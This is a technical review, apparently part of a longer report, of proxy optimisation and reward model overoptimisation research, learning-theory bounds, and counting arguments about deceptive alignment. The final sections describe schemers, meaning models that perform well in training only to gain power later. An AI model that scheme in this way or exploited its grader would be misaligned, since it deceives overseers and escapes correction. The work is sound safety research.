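When value and error are independent and normal with equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. Suppose the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with many more extreme values, while value still has a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores 10 then has an expected value of about 0.4, and one that scores 100 has an expected value of about 0.04. Scores that high almost always come from a single huge error, because a very high value is much less likely. Selecting harder eventually yields candidates that are no better on average than a random draw.

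A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x as x grows. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about training with a KL penalty. If the score is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, then for any target score and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has a mean score above the target. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence close to zero also keeps its mean close to that of the starting model. The mean score can therefore rise without limit with no real improvement in true value. Neither result requires value and error to be independent.

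The proof works by moving a little probability to the far tail. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². An error above a million then has a base probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces errors this large 0.1% of the time has a divergence of only about 0.02 nats, but it adds at least 1,000 to the mean score. If the chance of an error above x were exp(−x), the one-in-a-trillion errors would start at 27.6, and the same shift would add only about 0.03 to the mean.

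They proved that the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true value as the developer relaxes the KL penalty if true value and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the score has a continuous distribution, and true value has no upper limit. They could not replace independence with some weaker conditions that look sufficient, such as an error that averages zero at every level of true value.

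Both results describe which policies exist or are optimal, but training may not find those policies. To see which case applies in practice, the researchers used an open reward model, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores, but those they found scored too low and were too improbable for the trick to work. No search can cover every string, but this is moderate evidence that heavy tails are not the problem with current graders.

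Light tails don't guarantee safety, because value and error may be related. Suppose a grader is perfectly accurate except on one answer in a million, which has a true value of −10 but always scores highest. The other answers have normally distributed true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's average true value is about 3.2 for the best of 1,000, 3.7 for the best of 10,000, 3.0 for the best of 100,000, and −4.5 for the best of a million. Someone who looked only at the averages up to 10,000 would see no problem, even though the failure rate had already risen from one in a million to 1%.

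One reason to expect such a relation is that improving what the grader measures can use up resources that other things need. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy ignores some of the features people care about. Under their assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20. If both start at 3, maximising the proxy raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

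If the same optimisation starts from 2 of each, it raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth uses this example to criticise the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say guarantees overoptimisation. The condition guarantees harm only if an ignored feature can fall far enough. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail under those too.

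### Overoptimising a reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model scores answers and is trained on human comparisons of them. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

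As optimisation against the proxy increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (β is no longer the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising further does harm. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, which made them harder to overoptimise. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

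Independent normal noise only slows improvement, so it could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Their explanation fits the later finding that reward models appear light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also suggests that dependence between value and error is the most likely explanation.

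In the same experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the researchers warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. Adding a KL penalty as a safeguard had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though this may depend on the training settings. The researchers also caution that the curves may not hold for a system that plans how to exploit a grader, because their own models were too weak to manipulate one deliberately.

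### What later work has added

Some newer training methods use the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

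The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The K part arises because the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The log M part arises similarly, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In the model, the policy has no information about any other answer, so it can do no better than find the best of those 2M. Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to log M, since a smaller limit wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Under this law, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

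To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the same proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the score grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(log M). Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law on human preferences or on models trained against the proxy. The law also concerns average reward, so a developer who follows it could reach the best average while multiplying the rate of some rare failure.

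In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives a proxy reward to an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. They compare the agent's performance with two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the skilled pursuit of an arbitrary reward, which they expect to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold T between the two baselines.

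Their first theorem gives the least information the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / a) × KL(T‖U)

U is the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward (with negative rewards counted as zero), and the KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities T and U. The attainability a is the chance that an agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. If T is 0.5, U is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, the designer must supply about four billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about four billion comparisons.

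The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the rewards of the others, and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. But people who would hate to see one city flooded would also hate to see another flooded, and a proxy that learns such patterns needs far fewer bits than one that must learn about each outcome separately. The four billion in the example is therefore weak evidence about real graders unless someone can show that such patterns stop holding among the strange outcomes a very capable agent could reach.

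In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues show that even a very poor proxy can be useful if a KL penalty restrains the agent enough. For any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and penalty beats the harmless baseline on average, as long as the harmless policies are not all equally good. This result is about averages, so it is compatible with a KL limit that permits a rare failure nearly half the time. Both theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward in advance. The researchers expect an agent that keeps asking about outcomes it is unsure of to need less information at the start.

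## Which models gradient descent selects, in theory and in experiment

The n-fold bound does not apply to gradient descent. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model's performance on its training examples predicts its performance on new ones, provides a different kind of limit on selection. Its earliest and most popular tool, according to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), is uniform convergence, which bounds the worst choice any search could make, regardless of how the search works.

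### Uniform convergence

The true error of a classifier is its error rate on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. If the classifier is chosen before seeing the training examples, they work like an opinion poll for estimating its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the training error on m examples differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples, the chance of a difference larger than 3 percentage points is at most about 3 in 100 million.

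Training breaks this guarantee because it chooses a classifier for its low error on the training examples, and that error may be low only by luck. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training and true error for every classifier the learner could choose. These candidates are called hypotheses, and the set of them is the hypothesis class, H. If no hypothesis in H has a gap above ε, then the selected one doesn't either, even if the learner is designed to pick the hypothesis that overfits most, meaning the one whose true error most exceeds its training error.

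For a finite class, the proof resembles that of the n-fold bound. The chance that at least one hypothesis has a large gap is at most the number of hypotheses times the chance for a single one, so a million hypotheses turn 3 in 100 million into at most 3%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

largest gap in H ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one hypothesis, 3.0 for a million and 4.0 for a trillion. Assuming the worst about the learner costs very little here, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

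For neural networks, the bound is very loose. An image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, has about 53 million bits. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap between its training and test error is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Even with one bit per parameter, the bound would be about 340 points. At 32 bits, lowering it to 10 points would take about 1.8 billion images.

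Counting is a crude way to measure a class, since many parameter settings compute nearly the same function. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure. It replaces the training labels with coin flips, +1 or −1, and measures how closely the best hypothesis in the class can match them, averaged over the flips. A class that can match almost any flips has a complexity near 1, so its bound is vacuous too.

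### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran a version of this test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, learned all of the random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, it also fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 85.8%. The researchers changed only the labels, and training on the random ones took just a little longer. A larger network learned 95% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

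They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2m + d parameters can produce any labelling of m inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 parameters. Among the possible networks of more than ten times that size, there is almost certainly one that classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. A bound on test error that holds for every possible network has to cover that one, so it puts no useful limit on the test error of the network that training selects.

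Developers discourage memorisation with regularisation, which includes any measure that favours simpler models. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception kept most of its test accuracy without two such measures, randomly cropping images and penalising large weights (parameters). Its accuracy was 89.1% with both and 85.8% with neither. The weight penalty alone did not stop Inception from memorising random labels, although it did stop another network, AlexNet.

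SGD found the networks that memorised random labels, which contradicts another reply, that SGD can reach only a much simpler set of networks than the architecture allows. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class would have left a high training error on those labels. Whatever keeps SGD away from bad networks must therefore depend on the data.

### The smallest possible class

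That suggests covering only the networks that SGD would output on the real task. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed examples, including a linear classifier and a wide neural network, in which gradient descent learns the task well. They then narrowed the set as far as possible, to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs with true error at most some small ε, and proved that a two-sided uniform convergence bound over that set is still at least 1 − ε.

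If every classifier in a set is good, a gap this large is possible only when training error exceeds test error, which is harmless. For a typical training set, some classifier in the set must get nearly every training example wrong, even though it gets nearly everything else right. Gradient descent would produce that classifier from a different training set, but never from the examples it gets wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter describe such classifiers as having boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have "microscopic complexities". Uniform convergence still counts the classifier's errors on those examples, because it considers every classifier with every training set, including pairs that training never produces.

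Published bounds also did badly in experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on images of handwritten digits with a batch size of 1. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds performed better with larger batches. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the paper's caveat that uniform convergence might still work when developers add explicit regularisation.

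These results don't contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable, although they seem to. Learnability requires a learner to succeed on every possible data distribution, so the theorem covers the worst case for the data as well as for the learner. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for this and still be unable to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

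### Algorithmic stability

Other bounds use what the learner does with the training data. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training examples, motivated one approach. They can fit any labelling, so the size of their class can't explain why they often generalise well. They do so because changing one training example affects predictions only for nearby inputs.

A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. The gap between true and training loss is then at most β on average, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in that the learner saw it, and swapping the two changes the loss by at most β.

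In 2016, Hardt and colleagues used this idea to bound the gap for SGD in terms of the number of steps, since one example has little influence on a short training run. Zhang, Hardt and colleagues point out that the result allows only a few passes over the data, and that uniform stability does not depend on the labels. A network trained on random labels is very unstable. It reproduces an image's label every time if the image is in the training set, but matches that label only about 10% of the time if the image is left out. Since β must cover every dataset, it has to allow for that 90-point change, even though the corresponding change with the true labels is about 14 points.

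Weaker definitions of stability average over the actual data and can distinguish the two cases. But the weakest of them is equivalent to the generalisation gap itself, so measuring it does not explain the gap.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds come closest to the notation of this report. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The analyst fixes a base distribution P over models before seeing the data, such as the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters. The learner then produces a distribution Q over models. In one standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every Q satisfies

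average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m))

KL(Q‖P) measures how far learning has moved probability away from the base distribution. Developers limit the same divergence when they optimise a language model against a grader. The other logarithm comes from requiring the bound to hold with high confidence, and it is only about 9 for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence. Like uniform convergence, the bound holds for any learner, but the gap it allows grows with how much selecting the learner does. If P is uniform over a finite class H and Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, KL(Q‖P) equals ln|H|, and the result is almost the finite-class bound.

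For example, a learner called guess-and-check draws random models from P until one fits every training example. If a single draw fits with probability p, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on true error stays below 10% as long as p is at least about one in 10⁴³⁰. The bound can therefore guarantee low error even when the models that fit are extremely rare under P. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives a similar account, in which guess-and-check effectively chooses from a finite class of about 1/p hypotheses.

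The bound also correctly gives no guarantee for random labels, since nothing learned from them can generalise. With ten classes, a draw from P matches a random labelling of m images with an average probability of one in 10^m, whatever P is. If Q fits these labels, KL(Q‖P) is therefore at least 2.3m on average, and the square root exceeds 1 however large m is. If the true labels are far easier to fit than random ones, the same formula may give a useful bound.

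PAC-Bayes bounds are hard to apply directly to an ordinary trained network, because SGD outputs a single setting of the parameters, and the divergence of a single point from a continuous prior P is infinite. Analysts therefore spread the posterior Q over settings near the trained one, so the bound describes a randomised version of the network. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, the bounds available in 2019 for unmodified deep networks were far too large for datasets of realistic size. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in their constructed examples.

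### Bad solutions that SGD can reach

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed that SGD can end up at one of the bad networks while training on the true labels, a possibility the theory leaves open. A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest possible loss, and a bad one fits the training set perfectly but does poorly on new data.

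In one experiment, researchers made several copies of each training image, blacked out some pixels at random in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, which required no knowledge of the true ones, and then continued training on the original images with the true labels. From this starting point, a ResNet18 network trained with plain SGD still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from a random start.

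Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, weight regularisation penalises large parameters, and momentum carries part of each step into the next.

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
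| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight regularisation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation contributes much more to good generalisation than is usually recognised. Their results only partly support this, because momentum alone closes almost the whole gap, and momentum changes how the optimiser takes steps rather than penalising complex models. It's safer to conclude that plain SGD is not enough to escape a bad start, but that most of the usual additions help a lot.

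How far the parameters moved during training suggests why. From the bad start, plain SGD moved them by only about a fifth of their final size, which was enough to correct the labels but changed little else. From a random start, it moved them by about 95% of their final size. With all three techniques, the parameters moved from the bad start by more than 12 times their final size, so they must have shrunk by a factor of at least 11.

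Once a network fits every example exactly, plain SGD stops moving, because the gradient is zero whichever examples are sampled. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, began from a similar bad start, with a test accuracy of 48%, and flipped a random fifth of the labels during training. Test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of the accuracy from an ordinary start. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, label noise acts like a penalty on sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. The penalty is stronger with larger steps and smaller batches.

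*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random labels can help a network learn from new images, but under other conditions can hurt it because the later layers become too specialised. The lasting damage in the experiment by Liu and colleagues may therefore depend partly on the masked copies and the reuse of the same images.

Nobody pretrains a classifier this way by accident, and networks trained from independent random starts tend to generalise about equally well. Bad global minima are reachable, but ordinary training rarely ends at one. No general theorem guarantees this, and *SGD Can Converge to Local Maxima* constructs worst-case loss functions on which SGD converges to a local maximum or favours sharp minima over flat ones.

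### The volume hypothesis

The common explanation for why ordinary training avoids bad solutions is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards simple models. Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. A random draw from the settings that fit would then generalise too. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, summarise this view as the claim that "any reasonable (non-adversarial) optimizer" would do. In this report's terms, SGD would be close to neutral selection among the models that fit.

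Guess-and-check, the obvious way to test this, is feasible only on small training sets. A network that assigned labels at random would fit 32 examples in two classes once in about 4 billion draws, and 600 examples in ten classes once in 10⁶⁰⁰. Real networks fit real data more easily than that, but the number of draws needed still rises very quickly with the number of examples.

The early results conflict. As Alexander and colleagues recount, Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent, and that wider networks did better. In 2024, Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment and found that guess-and-check did worse and that extra width helped only gradient descent. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier finding to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the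 loss, but Peleg and Hein's own tests used at most 32 training examples in two classes.

Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with much more data. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how many parameter settings have each combination of training loss and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common test performance among low-loss settings often matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

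Pakman and colleagues suspected that these findings differ because the datasets differ in size, so they tested sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so there were 2 to the power of 75,958 possible networks. To estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to return to it. Once the visits even out, the accumulated penalties can be used to estimate how common each combination is. The longest run took 645 hours.

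The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image with the average test accuracy from SGD. Sampling these networks at random would almost always give the most common accuracy. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and network | 30 images: random / SGD | 300 images: random / SGD | 600 images: random / SGD |
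|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 55.9% | 66.6% / 78.3% | 75.0% / 81.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 46.2% | 70.5% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 58.0% | 68.7% / 83.6% | 77.1% / 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 56.3% | 62.1% / 69.4% | 67.3% / 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 49.9% | 61.5% / 67.6% | 65.6% / 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 76.9% | 68.1% / 79.8% |

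SGD's advantage shrinks sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images it grows slightly in three of the six rows, but this may be noise, since SGD's results vary by several points between runs. At 600 images SGD is still ahead by 7 to 12 points.

Whether gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrinks with more data can depend on how one measures it. The researchers also trained the networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as this method with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Over the same range, the gap in percentage points fell from 30 to 13.5. Against SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The results fit the claim that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data, but they don't show that random sampling ever does as well as gradient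 descent.

A related finding is more relevant to rare failures. As the training set grew, test accuracy varied less among the networks that fit it, so a smaller share of them were much worse than the typical one.

### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that neither explanation is right in general. They studied a much simpler problem, recovering a hidden matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In their experiments the matrix had 25 entries and the learner had only 15 measurements. These were enough because the matrix had rank one, meaning that its rows were all multiples of a single row, so nine numbers described it completely. The learner represented its answer as a product of other matrices, which corresponded to a network's layers.

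As the layers become wider, guess-and-check does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. The entries of a very wide product of random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about anything they didn't cover. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small random start recovers the hidden matrix in one such case, a linear product of two matrices. Together, these results were, to the researchers' knowledge, the first proof of a case in which guess-and-check generalises worse than gradient descent.

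Guess-and-check becomes nearly perfect as the product gets deeper, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. The theorem assumes that the hidden matrix also has rank one, so the deep product's bias matches the answer. If the hidden matrix had a higher rank, the same bias could mislead the learner. Both theorems need very wide or very deep products, and they rely on activation functions (the operations between layers) that real networks seldom use. Pakman and colleagues found that extra width generally helped random sampling a little, so the width theorem does not apply directly even to small image classifiers.

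### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a trained network, moved its parameters in random directions, and recorded how far they could go before its outputs changed noticeably. From these distances they estimated the volume of the region around the network, and so the probability that a random starting network would fall in it. Simple averaging usually gives estimates that are millions of orders of magnitude too small, because the region extends unusually far in a few directions, and these account for most of its volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled the flatter directions more often and corrected the estimate for this bias.

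For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the region's estimated volume is one part in 10 to the power of 360 million. In PAC-Bayes terms, describing the region takes about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly one billion needed to store the parameters at 32 bits each. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the distribution of starting parameters is a poor base distribution for trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

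Volume shrinks throughout training as a network learns more, so Pythia's tiny volume does not make it a bad model, and the useful comparison is between networks that fit the same data. The researchers therefore trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a term to its loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, which makes its training adversarial selection in the sense used here. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss, but it generalised worse than the normal one and ended up with a smaller volume, which fits the volume hypothesis. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

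The difference in volume was visible even on training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that similar measurements will eventually help detect hidden behaviour such as scheming. Their experiment is a modest start, since the poisoned network was just a poor classifier and they had a normal network to compare it with.

They reject the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which SGD samples from all parameter settings in exact proportion to volume and fit to the data. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, they show that SGD concentrates on some directions much faster than this version allows. They find it more plausible that SGD ends up in each region with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume. Testing this would require measuring what share of starting points lead to each region, which nobody has done for a large network.

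### What counts as a good solution

Pakman and colleagues object that volume can't be the basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the examples it is later given, not just on the training set. They prefer the explanation that random networks tend to compute simple functions, which happen to suit many real tasks.

All these experiments are limited in what they can show about rare failures, because they count a solution as good if it has high average accuracy on new examples from the same source. A classifier that fails badly on one image in a million would still count as good. The PAC-Bayes bound has the same limitation, since it limits average error and is seldom tighter than a few percentage points.

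The networks are also small, and most of them only classify images, so it makes little sense to ask what they are aiming at. Two far more capable systems could pursue different aims and still give the same answers on every training and test example, and both would then belong to the volume of good solutions. Counting arguments about misaligned models are attempts to estimate how that volume divides between such systems, but none of these experiments measured that division.

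## Do rare bad models matter if training is not looking for them?

Suppose that one in a billion of the networks that fit some training set is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Someone who plans for the worst case will worry about that network because it exists. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that its existence is not what matters:

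1. SGD does not favour a model for being misaligned.
2. A misaligned model that training never produces does no harm.
3. The danger of a training run therefore depends on how common misaligned models are among those it might produce, not on whether any exist.

If half of the policies that SGD might find were aligned, he writes, people would have a 50% chance of surviving.

"How common" has to refer to Q(B), the probability that training selects a bad model, not to P(B), the share of bad models in the base distribution. The conclusion is then true of every selector, including an attacker, since the expected harm of a choice always depends on how likely the bad choices are. If a competent attacker can reach a bad candidate, we can infer that Q(B) is close to 1. The first premise matters because it rules out this inference for SGD. But it doesn't show that Q(B) is small, because SGD is mostly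 a proxy selector and can make bad models more or less common than a random draw would.

Image classifiers show that bad models can exist even if training rarely produces them. Ordinary training rarely ends at one of the bad networks that fit the training set, even though these are usually close in parameter space to the good networks it does find, as Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

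### The counting argument

Shlegeris's conclusion is only reassuring if misaligned models are rare among those that training might produce, and several researchers have argued that they are not. Hubinger and colleagues claim that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A robustly aligned model has the training objective as its own. A deceptively aligned one has some other objective, and does what training rewards because it expects this to serve that objective later. Of the many objectives that agree with the intended one on all the training data, few agree with it everywhere. Once a model has worked out what training rewards, it can score well with any of these objectives, so training does much less to change the one it has. It will therefore probably keep one of the many that agree with the intended objective only on the training data.

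In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) starts with the simpler question of how likely a random model with a perfect score is to be deceptive. In an analogy he credits to Shlegeris, God wants people who act according to his values. Jesus does so because he has the same values, Martin Luther because he wants to follow the Bible, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven. There is one Jesus and a few Luthers, but anyone who shares Pascal's beliefs about heaven can be a Pascal, whatever else they care about. A random well-behaved person is therefore most likely to be a Pascal.

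Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument most carefully. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. To get a high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as doing well in training is a good way to get them. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score highly, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

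This version, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, treats SGD as equally likely to pick any individual model. Carlsmith does not endorse it. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob probably ate Chinese food, unless he prefers Mexican. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes should give the number of restaurants some weight, but not treat it as conclusive.

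He also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large majority. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps could cancel the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. But the halving only helps if it removes a larger share of schemers than of non-schemers. Both kinds score well by assumption, so selection has to act on some other difference between them. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, since it must work out why good performance serves its goal and watch for a chance to stop performing well. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from being free to have simpler goals.

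A looser argument, which he calls hazy, does move him. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a strong reason why training would avoid it. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better than human model that is goal-directed, understands its own situation, and has had standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks.

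### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network that generalises has to do something specific on new examples, whereas a network that has only memorised its training set can do anything on them. Networks that only memorise therefore outnumber those that generalise, so by this argument SGD should produce one that only memorises.

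Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function drawn at random from those that fit the training problems would have a one in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right, so it would almost certainly fail a test. But trained networks do learn to add. Wider networks, which can express more functions, also tend to generalise better, although the counting argument predicts they would do worse.

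They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely, but its answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The question has no answer until one specifies how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

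Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain countable goals. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, and training shapes that behaviour directly. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### What to count

The parody refutes a uniform count over functions, but SGD selects parameter settings, and counting those gives a different result. Suppose a network has N bits of parameters and some behaviour requires k of them to have particular values. Then 2^(N − k) settings produce that behaviour, and a behaviour that requires ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many settings. Storing 992 unrelated sums takes about 14,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes fewer, most of the settings that fit the data will add correctly. One reply to Belrose and Pope therefore treats the simplicity and counting arguments as two forms of the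 same argument, neither of which predicts overfitting.

By the same reasoning, the reply continues, "the goal is" takes fewer bits to specify than "the goal is helpfulness", so a model with whatever goal happens to complete the phrase could be more common than a helpful one. This assumes that any goal would lead a capable model to behave well in training. According to the reply, deception does take more computation than honesty, but this may matter very little.

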